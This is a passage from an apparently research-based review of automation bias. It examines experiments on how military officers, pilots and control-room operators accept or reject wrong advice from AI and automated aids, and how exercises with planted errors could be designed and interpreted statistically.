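The result also doesn't show that personnel were wrong to prefer intelligence from human analysts. A small, reasonable doubt about the system could explain both the preference and why the gap grew with the expected harm. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right about targets 90% of the time and the system 85%. If few civilians are nearby, the officer might require 80% certainty and approve strikes based on either source. If many are nearby, the officer might require 88% and approve only strikes based on human analysis.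 The officer's doubt about the system is the same in both cases, but it changes the decision only when the required certainty is higher.

This example also shows why closing the gap isn't necessarily an improvement. The abstract says explanations reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. According to a commenter on Schneier's post, the explanations in the second experiment were three points of source data for each strike. If three plausible details raised the officer's confidence in the system from 85% to 90%, the gap would disappear, even if the system identified targets no better than before. To tell whether explanations improved judgment, the researchers would need separate approval rates for correct and wrong recommendations.

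If the reader's summary is right, the first experiment had no such details. The estimated effect of the explanations would then come from comparing two separate experiments, whose participants may also have differed in other ways.

### French aircrew choosing between two sources

In *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) had people choose between a human and an AI. The participants were 37 French military student pilots, aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons, aged 29 to 46. The task simulated close air support, which means attacking ground enemies near friendly troops. The operational group had done this in real life.

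In each trial, participants read a description of the target and saw two satellite images of different places, one from a joint terminal attack controller (a soldier who guides aircraft from the ground) and one from an autonomous drone with AI. The screen showed how reliable each source was (20%, 50%, 70% or 90%), and participants had five seconds to choose an image. Everyone did 64 trials, four for each combination of reliabilities.

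| Stated reliability | Students choosing the human's image | Operational aircrew choosing the human's image |
|---|---|---|
| Human more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both the same | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

The operational aircrew and the students both mostly followed the more reliable source. When the human and the AI were equally reliable, the aircrew clearly preferred the human. The students leaned the same way, but their result could be chance (p = 0.07). Based on earlier research, Marchand and colleagues had expected the older group to favour the AI.

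They conclude that experienced aircrew prefer the human more strongly than students do, but the difference between the groups when the two sources were equally reliable was not significant either (p = 0.08). The other rows suggest instead that experience made people pay more attention to reliability, even when the AI was the more reliable source. Across the trials in which one source was better, the operational aircrew were significantly more likely than the students to choose it. When the AI was better, the aircrew chose it 72% of the time and the students 63%, although this difference alone could be due to chance.

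Still, operational aircrew went against the more reliable source in 28% of trials when it was the AI, but only 11% when it was the human. This looks like underreliance on the AI, because the researchers had matched the images so that neither was the more likely choice, which left stated reliability as the main basis for choosing. But no answer counted as correct, so the study can't give an error rate. Participants also had to accept one of the two sources, whereas a real pilot might reject both or ask for another look.

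### How the same officers could look biased and averse

Researchers could draw opposite conclusions about the same officers because the experiments counted different things:

| Study | Decision | Main result counted |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Identify an aircraft, see advice, reconsider | Changes of answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same | Changes of answer, and acceptance of wrong AI advice |
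| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve or refuse a strike | Approvals with AI or human intelligence |
| Marchand and colleagues | Choose between two images | Choices of the human's image |

Officers who prefer human analysts' recommendations to AI's may still be rubber-stamping both. Suppose officers can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, and approve 95% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 90% of those that software recommends. A study comparing the two sources would correctly find that these officers are reluctant to use AI, and a study that planted errors would correctly find that they accept 90% of the software's wrong recommendations.

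The timing of the advice may also matter. The cadets answered before they saw it, as did the trauma clinicians, who rarely gave up a correct first answer. The cadets' rate of 8.3% may therefore underestimate the rate for people who start from a list of targets produced by software.

The tasks also differed in the consequences of rejecting the advice. Either mistake in identifying an aircraft is dangerous, since one endangers a friendly crew and the other lets an enemy through. An officer who refuses a strike avoids killing anyone for the moment, though an enemy may escape, so a refusal could reflect reluctance to use the system or reluctance to kill. *Black Box Warfare* partly separates these motives by offering human intelligence as a comparison. Another test would have the system sometimes advise against a strike that other information supports. Officers who distrust the system would tend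 to ignore that warning too, while those who want stronger evidence before killing would probably heed it.

High stakes alone don't seem to explain the results. Marchand and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people chose between a human and an automated source. In Lyons and Stokes's experiment, 40 people at an air base, aged 36 on average, chose the automated source more often as the risk rose. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment, 126 students showed no significant preference for either source. The two groups differed in age and work experience, so the effect of high stakes may depend on people's background.

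The human source also matters, because an AI that compares well with a stranger might compare badly with a trusted colleague. French operational aircrew knew the work of ground controllers from real missions. The cadets received only a one-line description of an anonymous analyst, and they switched about as often for the analyst (6.1%) as for the AI (6.5%).

People may also change their minds about a source after using it. In an experiment by Merritt and colleagues, reviewed in the French study, participants at first favoured the automated source, then moved towards the human over repeated interactions. But familiarity could also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A targeting system that had been right for months could therefore produce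 more overreliance than a short experiment in which half the advice is wrong.

### Small error rates and long target lists

Even if officers are as careful as the cadets, they could still approve many wrong targets. Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets AI can generate than about automation bias. He compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. He is concerned that armies will attack far more lawful targets than they could before, but the same increase would also multiply mistakes.

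Suppose that one target in ten is wrong, whether people or software selected it. Officers who approved everything from the human-led process would approve 10 wrong targets a year. The AI's 18,250 targets would include 1,825 wrong ones. If officers missed 8.3% of these, the rate at which cadets followed wrong advice, they would approve about 150. They might miss a larger share, because reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour day leaves less than ten minutes for each.

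## Does practising with a faulty system teach people to check it?

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but nobody had varied their training, so the comparison couldn't show whether training was the reason. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology let some people see an automated aid fail, only warned others that it could, and recorded who checked its advice afterwards. People who had seen a failure checked more and made fewer errors, but mainly for the kind of failure they had seen. It is unclear whether they still made fewer errors after the aid had worked reliably for two hours.

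### A spacecraft's air supply

The participants, all engineering students, looked after a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within a target range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. The operator must then find the cause, order the right repair and steady the affected subsystem during the 60 seconds the repair takes. The operator must also attend to two small extra tasks, recording a reading once a minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appears.

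An aid called AFIRA raises the alarm and offers a diagnosis. Most versions also list the steps to take, and the most automated one carries them out once the operator agrees. The researchers decide in advance which diagnoses will be wrong.

Operators can check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds, so the computer can log what each person looked at. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out which checks each diagnosis requires. The simplest faults need two readings and harder ones need three or four. The hardest need two readings and two test interventions, to tell apart two possible causes. The checking score is the share of these steps that the operator completes before ordering a repair, so someone who opens three of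 four necessary readings scores 75%.

This measures complacency more directly than a questionnaire, and it works even when the aid is right. But it can't show whether the person took in what they saw. Scores from different experiments aren't always comparable, because an earlier version counted every relevant reading and the 2012 score counts only the strictly necessary ones.

### Seeing a failure and hearing about one

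*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes the laboratory's first training experiment, which had 24 participants. During practice, the diagnostic aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often when the aid reported no fault.

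The experiment was too small to show much about commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants, or five people, accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five people were in the same group.

Bahner and colleagues then ran a companion experiment with a different failure, in which the aid raised no alarm when a fault occurred. They again recruited 24 students, but dropped one who didn't follow the procedure. Everyone practised on ten faults. The aid missed two of them for one group and caught all ten for the other. Participants in the first group had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each practice unit how well they had done, so the missed alarms were hard to overlook. Both groups received an explicit warning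 that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| | Had met missed alarms in training | Had only received a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute, just before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
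| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |

The percentages for the first missed alarm fit 2 out of 11 people and 8 out of 10, so two of the 23 participants seem to be missing from the count. Even if both had received only the warning and had noticed the fault, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.03).

By the second missed alarm, the two groups performed almost equally well. The warned group had apparently learned from a single miss during the test what the other group had learned in training. But most of the warned group had first let a fault run until cabin conditions were extremely critical, a mistake people can make safely in an exercise.

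### Does the lesson carry over to other faults?

In the companion experiment, the benefit did not seem to extend to diagnoses. Participants opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, with no significant difference between the groups. Seventeen of the 23 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, split almost equally between the groups. In the first experiment, the training had improved checking of diagnoses but had not changed how closely people watched for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function that an aid performs.

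The evidence on commission errors is weaker than the evidence on checking. Everyone had experienced two missed alarms in the test before the wrong diagnosis appeared, so the study compared people who had experienced four missed alarms with people who had experienced two. That comparison can't show what the training alone did. With groups this small, the study could also have missed a real difference of 30 percentage points. The checking scores avoid the first problem because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test.

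Still, it is striking that about three-quarters of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis when the aid had missed a fault only one step earlier.

The group that met missed alarms in practice may have had a sensible reason to keep trusting the aid's diagnoses. They saw it overlook two faults out of ten and correctly diagnose the other eight, which was good evidence that they should watch the gauges in quiet periods but not that the diagnoses were unreliable. Bahner and colleagues regard this ability to judge functions separately as desirable. It becomes a problem only if a trainer assumes that one demonstration of failure has made people careful in general. An older experiment by Muir and Moray, which they cite, found that distrust did spread from one function to another, so people may not judge functions separately in every system.

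In a flood service, an exercise in which the AI fails to flag a rising river would therefore teach officials to watch the river, but they might still accept a recommendation to evacuate the wrong district.

### How long does it last?

A larger experiment tested whether the effect of a failure fades as the aid continues to work properly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in *Misuse of automation* (2010), and Manzey and colleagues reported on the same 88 participants again in 2012. All had passed a test of managing faults by hand. They practised with an aid that was always right, and the researchers warned them to check it anyway.

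Half the participants received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by another wrong one. The other half received their first wrong diagnosis at the end of the session.

| | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Accepted it after 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
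| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

This is the best evidence from Berlin that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors as well as complacency, but it is only just statistically significant. An exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.049 for the difference between 9 and 2, and one more error in the second group would have made it non-significant.

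The researchers compared trust and checking over time in the two groups that worked for two hours. After an early failure, people's stated trust in the aid fell sharply. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover and never quite reached the other group's level. But these people completed 97.4% of the necessary checking steps, compared with 92.0% for people who had seen no failure, and the gap showed no sign of closing. A trainer who relied on questionnaires would have concluded that the lesson was wearing off, but the click log showed people checking as carefully as before.

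Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. This is true of checking, but less clear for errors. After 5 correct diagnoses, there were six errors without the early failure and none with it. After 20, there were three without it and two with it, which is no evidence of a benefit. The protection may have faded, or the change may be chance, and groups of 22 are too small to tell. Two hours is also a short time to study such effects, which Manzey and colleagues point out develop over months and years outside the laboratory, and this experiment did not test anyone again a week later.

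A longer run of correct advice did not lead more people to accept a wrong diagnosis. Six of 44 people accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 5 of 44 did so after 20. The researchers had expected a long run to make people careless, because each time people skip a check without penalty, the next check seems less necessary. In another experiment in the 2012 paper, people did open fewer readings over time, but they dropped the ones that were useful but not necessary. This saved effort without making their checks less complete.

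### Looking at the gauge without seeing it

That other experiment shows why a rule to check everything isn't enough. Manzey and colleagues gave 42 people one of three versions of the aid and had 14 others work without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave its first wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 accepted it, although the researchers had explicitly warned them to check. Thirteen of the 14 people without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the necessary information was available.

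Only 7 of the 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed and still accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted.

The timing of their clicks suggests why some people missed the error. Those who caught it spent longer than usual on each reading, as one would if a number looked wrong, while those who missed it moved through the readings at their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues think the people who missed it looked at the readings without registering what they showed.

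To test this, the researchers stopped the 88-person experiment as soon as each participant had decided about the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who had accepted the diagnosis:

- 6 had not completed the necessary checks
- 4 had completed them but couldn't correctly report what they had seen
- 1 could report the contradiction and had accepted the diagnosis anyway, for no clear reason

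Three of the four people who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it was much lower. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four couldn't recall everything they had checked.

Someone who noticed the low flow figure might still remember it as normal after accepting a diagnosis that implies a normal flow, so memory is an imperfect test of attention. Whether these people failed to notice the figure or misremembered it, the log would have recorded them as careful checkers.

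An official trained to follow a checklist before accepting an AI's recommendation can open the river gauge, tick the box and approve the evacuation without noticing that the river is falling. A trainer could instead ask the official to say what the gauge shows and whether it fits the recommendation. The Berlin experiments didn't test this approach, but it targets the error that four or five of the 11 people made.

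People also seem to learn different things from failures. In the missed-alarm experiment, participants who caught the final wrong diagnosis had been checking 89% of the relevant readings all along, while those who accepted it had been checking 49%. Seeing a failure may give people in the second group a reason to check more, but people who already open every reading need to learn to compare the readings with the advice.

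### An aid that disappears and an aid that is wrong

An outage is the easiest AI failure to stage in an exercise. The facilitator announces that the system is down, and the team continues without it. This tests a useful skill, but people cope much better with an outage than with wrong advice.

Manzey and colleagues observed the same people under both kinds of failure, a wrong diagnosis and the loss of the aid. The wrong diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 participants. Shortly afterwards, participants began a final 40-minute block without any aid. They diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, which they had also worked by hand, and faster. The comparison makes the outage look easier to handle, because participants knew the aid was gone but had no warning of the wrong diagnosis.

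In an experiment published in 2015, participants in a similar simulation got used to an aid that worked perfectly. The aid then unexpectedly disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. Losing the aid slowed people down but reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses only modestly. Wrong advice reduced it much more. Operators without a diagnosis know they still have to find one, but wrong advice may lead them to think the work is finished.

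However, *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* also found that people diagnosed and managed a fault significantly worse when a previously available aid failed for the first time.

Practising without the aid also helps people maintain the skills that the aid would otherwise replace. In the final block of the Berlin experiment, people who had used the most automated version were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than at the start, while those who had used the other two versions had improved considerably. The most automated version had steadied the system for its users, so they had missed three blocks of practice. Their ability to diagnose faults did not decline, presumably because they had still been checking the diagnoses.

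In Berlin, the version of the aid made no significant difference to how many people accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of 14 accepted it with the version that only diagnosed, 7 of 14 with the version that also listed actions, and 5 of 14 with the version that carried them out. The groups were too small to rule out a difference, and Manzey and colleagues cite Sarter and Schroeder's experiment on aircraft icing, in which wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response as well as describing the problem.

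### Can training prevent automation bias?

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals.

The Berlin experiments mostly show that warning people an aid can fail isn't enough to make them check it reliably. The researchers warned everyone, but 8 of the 10 people counted in the warning-only group overlooked the first missed alarm, and 18 of 42 people accepted the first wrong diagnosis in the experiment that compared versions of the aid. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may still have done some good.

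The review's conclusion about training is right only if "prevented" means eliminated. Two of 44 people still accepted a wrong diagnosis after meeting an earlier one, and 2 of 11 still overlooked a missed alarm after training. But a fall in commission errors from 20% to 5% would be worth having in any control room, and a fire chief who read only the review's conclusion might cancel a useful exercise. In 2012, Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the review, and his colleagues were more hopeful, writing that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

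It is hard to predict how useful practice with a faulty system would be. Across these very similar experiments, the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 12% to 74%. The participants were students who worked alone and had spent several hours learning the system. They resembled new control-room staff in some ways, but the results don't show whether an experienced duty officer would change a habit after a single session with a faulty system.

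### Does more checking mean rejecting good advice?

People could avoid every commission error by ignoring the aid, but they would also lose its correct advice, so any training that makes them suspicious might do more harm than good. In the experiment that compared versions of the aid, participants faced 18 faults that it diagnosed correctly and one that it got wrong over the three blocks with an aid. Accuracy with the aid was about 100% on the 18 and 57% on the other, or roughly 18.6 correct out of 19. Without the aid, accuracy was 91% on the 18 and 93% on the other, or about 17.3 correct.

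Perfect checking would have improved the first group's result by about 0.4 of a fault, while giving up on the aid would have worsened it by about 1.3. A lesson that put people off the aid entirely would therefore have hurt their results about three times as much as a lesson that taught perfect checking would have helped.

Nothing in the Berlin results suggests that experiencing failures had this effect. In the 88-person experiment, people who had seen an early failure completed more checks without taking significantly longer to decide. The published results don't include how often they rejected correct diagnoses, so they may have rejected some they should have accepted.

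One reason to expect a small loss is that operators could check the diagnosis against the readings, so even a suspicious operator could accept one that matched. The trauma clinicians had no such test for a recommendation to transfuse a child, and teaching them that the system could be wrong might simply have made them reject more advice, both good and bad.

Making people decide before they see the advice carries that risk too, as with the clinicians who stuck to wrong answers despite good advice. Checking helps people tell good advice from bad, while deciding first mainly gives them a position to defend. An exercise could combine the two by having officials write down what the gauges show, rather than what they would do, before they see the recommendation.

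### Teaching people about AI

A course that teaches staff that AI makes mistakes gives them roughly the same information as the warned groups had in Berlin. The military surveys can't show whether such a course would do more than a warning, because they compared people who already differed in their AI background. To learn whether it works, researchers would have to give the course to some staff and not others, then test both groups with planted errors.

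Even telling people exactly what a system leaves out does not always lead them to check for it. The airline pilots knew that their AI used only the information in the table, yet most of those who received recommendations alone forgot about traffic at Hanover. By analogy with the Berlin training, they might have done better after a practice flight in which the AI recommended a crowded airport. They would then have learned about traffic, but it is much less certain that they would also have thought of a closed fuel depot.

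This makes it harder to design training for people who use an AI that writes whole plans. The simulated life-support system could break in nine ways, and the aid had a few separate functions, so a trainer could demonstrate a failure of each function. An evacuation plan drafted by a language model might contain a wrong road, an outdated shelter list and an unrealistic travel time, and no trainer can demonstrate every possible error in advance. Practice would have to teach a method that applies to all of them, such as checking each important claim against a source outside the AI.

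The simulation also gave operators feedback on their mistakes. When an operator ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red, and the operator knew within about a minute that the diagnosis had failed. An official who accepts a poor evacuation plan in a tabletop exercise gets no such feedback unless the facilitator provides it.

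## Why might people rely on AI differently in an exercise and in a real emergency?

The Berlin students worked with their aid for a few hours, knew they were in an experiment, and had no real crew depending on them. An official who uses an AI adviser at work may go weeks without encountering an error. When the AI does make one, the official may be tired or frightened, and will have to answer for the outcome. Some of these differences probably make people rely on AI less in exercises than at work, and others more, so no single correction can turn an exercise result into a forecast for a real emergency.

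### Errors are rarer at work

Suppose 1% of an AI's recommendations are wrong and an exercise includes 40 of them. About two-thirds of such exercises would contain no errors (0.99^40 ≈ 67%). These exercises could test whether officials reject good advice but not whether they accept bad advice, and the officials would finish without having seen the AI make a mistake. An exercise would need 299 recommendations to have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

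Designers plant errors in exercises so that researchers have enough wrong recommendations to study. If an AI that is wrong 1% of the time at work gives 10 wrong recommendations out of 40 in an exercise, it is wrong 25 times as often as usual. Participants who notice the higher error rate have good reason to rely on the AI differently.

The cost-loss rule shows why. Say a wrong recommendation does 50 times as much harm as a check costs in time and effort, and a check always reveals the error. Checking then pays when more than 2% of recommendations are wrong. An officer who understood this would check everything in the exercise and nothing at work, without having changed their opinion of AI or become any less conscientious. (If an error did 1,000 times as much harm, checking would pay in both places.)

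Frequent errors in an exercise also change when it makes sense to overrule the AI. If a gauge reading is ten times as common with wrong recommendations as with right ones, seeing it raises the chance that the recommendation is wrong from 25% to 77% in the exercise, but only from 1% to 9% at work. Officials who learned in the exercise to reject advice whenever they saw that reading would, at work, reject about ten right recommendations for every wrong one.

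*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that automation can be worse than none if it is less than about 70 to 75% reliable. An AI that makes ten errors in 40 recommendations is right 75% of the time, so participants who ignored it might have judged it well. People also tend to underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly because they expect it to be flawless. An exercise in which the AI makes many errors could strengthen this tendency.

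Laboratory experiments have the same problem. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested software that recommended plans and was right 90% of the time in its "high" reliability version and 65% in its "low" one. Over 120 trials, the high-reliability version would make about 12 errors, whereas an AI with a 1% error rate would make about one.

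The limited evidence on more reliable systems suggests that exercises with frequent AI errors understate overreliance. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation-bias errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In Berlin, people were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, but 20 is a short run compared with the average of 99 correct recommendations between errors from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time.

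Designers can't make rare errors both rare and plentiful, but they can limit the damage:

- They can tell participants that the exercise contains far more errors than the real system makes, and give them the real rate afterwards. This won't remove suspicion during the exercise, but it should stop people from taking a false error rate back to work.
- They can give different groups different error rates, such as one in 4, one in 10 and one in 40. If overreliance rises steadily as errors become rarer, it is probably higher still at one in 100.
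- They can put the errors where the real system would make them. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment on steering ships past each other in which the automation was wrong more often on harder problems, because its designers considered this realistic. Participants in such an exercise can learn to check the hard cases most carefully, which would still be useful when errors are rare.

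### How much can twenty errors show?

Planting enough errors to observe some behaviour doesn't mean there are enough to estimate a rate. If a team follows 2 of 20 wrong recommendations, the obvious estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The team could be nearly immune to bad advice or could accept almost a third of it. Larger numbers help slowly:

| Wrong recommendations | Followed | 95% interval for the true rate | Recommendations needed if 1% are wrong |
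|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Under 1% to 45% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 6% to 15% | 20,000 |

These intervals assume that responses are independent, which is optimistic. A team that trusts the AI too much will probably accept several errors, and a team that catches one error may become suspicious of the AI's other recommendations. If four teams each face five wrong recommendations, and the correlation between responses from the same team is 0.3, the 20 responses carry about as much information as 9 responses from separate teams.

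To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 independent responses to wrong advice in each of the two groups being compared. One county's annual exercise can't provide that many, but 40 counties running the same scenario, with the same ten planted errors, would provide 400. Researchers could randomly assign the counties to one of two displays or two kinds of training, although responses from the same county would still be related and so not fully independent.

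Researchers can also collect more data from each exercise by recording what people check, as the Berlin laboratory did. An exercise with 40 recommendations yields 40 observations of checking even if the AI makes no mistakes. But some people open the right reading and still miss the error, so researchers still need to plant some errors.

### Pilots who knew what was coming

People who take part in an exercise usually know that something will go wrong. Researchers have studied the effect of this expectation most closely in airline pilots, who regularly practise emergencies in simulators.

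Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how 18 active Boeing 747 pilots handled emergencies in a realistic 747 simulator. The emergencies included an engine failure on take-off and a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when emergencies appeared as they did in training. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, and some didn't recognise what was happening.

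It isn't clear how much of this was due to surprise. The pilots may also have found the unfamiliar versions harder, and the researchers did not report checking whether anyone was surprised. The person in the other pilot's seat was working with the researchers and helped only when asked, so participants had less support than they would on a real flight.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, addressed the first problem by giving 20 pilots the same stall twice. Once, they told the pilots to expect a stall when crossing a landmark. The other time, the pilots believed they had moved on to a different part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, and the stall began while they were looking away from the instruments to rate how sick they felt. The expected stall came first for half the pilots and second for the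 rest.

The researchers scored each recovery on four criteria, such as whether the pilot began by lowering the nose. Six pilots met the same number of criteria both times, 14 met fewer when surprised, and none met more. On average, pilots met 1.35 fewer criteria when surprised. All the pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. The question about sickness had also distracted them, so the experiment measured the combined effect of surprise and distraction, which often occur together in a real emergency.

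Pilots in a US government experiment followed the procedure even less closely, though the experiment had no comparison condition. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, told 45 airline pilots that they were flying an approach to Washington's Reagan National Airport to get used to the simulator. At 2,100 feet, a tailwind rose to 74 knots in five seconds and stalled the aircraft. Fewer than a quarter of the pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure, although the researchers had just briefed them on it. Fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. Every pilot agreed that the stall had surprised them. But the procedure was fairly new, and the pilots had not yet practised it in the simulator that day, so they might have made some of the same mistakes even if they had expected the stall.

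These pilots weren't taking advice from an AI, so the experiments measured how surprise affects practised skills, not how it affects reliance on AI. But checking a recommendation is also a practised skill. An official may do it well in an exercise announced as a trial of the AI, where everyone expects the AI to fail, but forget to do it in a real emergency, when a dyke breaches and the recommendation looks reasonable. Announced exercises therefore probably understate overreliance. They could also understate underreliance, since someone who misreads a confusing situation may reject a correct recommendation that doesn't fit their understanding of it.

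### Can designers bring surprise into an exercise?

Casner advised trainers to vary how people practise emergencies and sometimes surprise them. A later simulator experiment in the Netherlands tested this with 20 airline pilots, who practised engine and rudder failures in a largely unfamiliar type of aircraft. Ten practised in a predictable order and knew which failure was coming. The other ten practised the same failures in mixed order, with different timing and wind, and knew only that something would go wrong.

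Afterwards, all 20 pilots faced an unannounced combination of engine and rudder problems on a new runway. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. This is a large difference for such a small change in training, but both groups had practised for only about half an hour and took the test soon afterwards, so the result doesn't show that the benefit lasts.

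The pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to what they had practised: the airspeed display gave false readings. Both groups took about the same time to identify the problem. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how engines, rudder and speed affect one another, without making them better at handling surprises in general. Similarly, officials who had seen an AI overlook road closures in several different ways might recognise the next overlooked closure but still accept an outdated population figure.

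Designers of AI exercises can borrow several of these methods by keeping the date secret, varying the type of error, or hiding the error inside an exercise about something else, such as a telephone failure. Afterward, they should ask participants whether they had expected the AI to be wrong, as Landman and colleagues asked pilots about the stall. Pilots in that experiment said the question and the need to look away were very realistic, and that believing a new phase had begun took them out of "performance mode". Designers can't use such tricks often, because officials who have been fooled once will look for them next time.

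Designers also can't surprise people with errors they haven't thought of themselves. Compton and colleagues quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that games at the US Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except kamikaze attacks. Designers can find errors they would not have invented by collecting them from a real AI.

An artificial exercise may also teach a bad habit. Schroeder and colleagues wanted pilots to practise recovering from a full stall, which meant flying past the point where the stall warning normally begins. They switched the warning off for this part so that pilots wouldn't practise ignoring it. A later experiment with 40 airline pilots tested whether deliberately flying past the warning was harmful. In a surprise test, pilots who had trained this way lowered the nose less aggressively and felt more time pressure than pilots who had always responded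 to the warning at once, but they were slightly better at recognising the signs of a stall. The researchers considered the overall effect positive. An exercise that leads people to reject one AI recommendation in four may carry a similar risk, which designers could reduce by ending the exercise with a long run of correct recommendations.

### When nobody is in danger

People in an exercise know, or soon suspect, that nobody will drown. This could affect reliance in either direction.

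Officials have more reason to check an AI's recommendation in a real emergency than in an exercise, because a mistake can hurt people. Checking takes the same effort in both, but an official who accepts a bad recommendation in an exercise risks only some embarrassment. If this argument is right, officials check less carefully in exercises, and exercises overstate how much they would over-rely on AI in a real emergency.

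But fear also makes careful thought harder. Psychologists have found that people under stress tend to take in less information and consider fewer options. In one experiment, pilots made worse decisions on computer tasks when they faced noise, time pressure and money at risk. In another, teams under increasing time pressure fell back on familiar methods that worked less well than those they had learned in training. A frightened official may therefore accept a recommendation on the screen without checking the gauge. Someone who has always distrusted software might instead ignore it out of habit.

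There is little direct evidence on how risk affects reliance. In Lyons and Stokes's experiment, people chose the automated source more often as the risk rose, but the risk was only simulated, so the result may not apply to real danger. The smoky corridor study is also inconclusive, because participants gave its emergency low scores for realism.

Even a convincing simulator may not produce real fear. The surprise stall in Landman and colleagues' experiment startled pilots more than the expected one, but they did not report significantly more anxiety. Their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both stalls. Landman and colleagues warn that the much greater stress of a real stall could impair pilots severely.

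Designers can add some consequences to an exercise. Merrill's flood experiment paid participants according to their results, and an exercise could give teams a budget that shrinks when they make mistakes. If people check the AI's recommendations more as the stakes rise from nothing to £20 to £200, researchers would learn the direction of the effect, though not how far it continues when lives are at risk. Designers can also add noise, interruptions and time pressure. They have less freedom to deceive people about the danger. Researchers could set off a smoke alarm in one campus building, but a false flood warning might lead to ambulances being sent out across a county.

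### Who takes the blame?

FEMA wants participants to treat an exercise as a no-fault environment. In a real emergency, an official may face an inquiry, a lawsuit or angry residents, and might act on an AI recommendation partly because of how the decision would look afterwards.

Suppose an official believes there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong and their own plan is right, and a 40% chance of the reverse. If people would blame the official equally for wrongly following the AI and for wrongly overruling it, the official should overrule it. If they would blame the official twice as much for wrongly overruling it, the expected blame is 0.8 for overruling (40% × 2) and 0.6 for following (60% × 1). An official who wanted to avoid blame would then follow a recommendation they thought was probably wrong, and would overrule the AI only if they were more than two-thirds sure it was wrong.

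Fear of blame could also make officials rely on AI less in a real emergency, rather than more. If an inquiry might ask why an experienced officer let a computer decide, officials might reject advice that they thought was probably right. Blame probably matters less in an exercise, so exercises will miss whichever effect it has.

The case that people might rely on AI differently in a real emergency than in an exercise rests mostly on argument. The trauma clinicians who expected lawyers or colleagues to make overruling the AI harder were predicting their own behaviour, which nobody observed. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who uses an AI system for chest pain because the department's guideline says so. The paper also says that automation bias is more likely when people have a heavy workload, a complex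 task and little time, all of which apply to this doctor. But a hypothetical example doesn't show how many real doctors would defer to the system.

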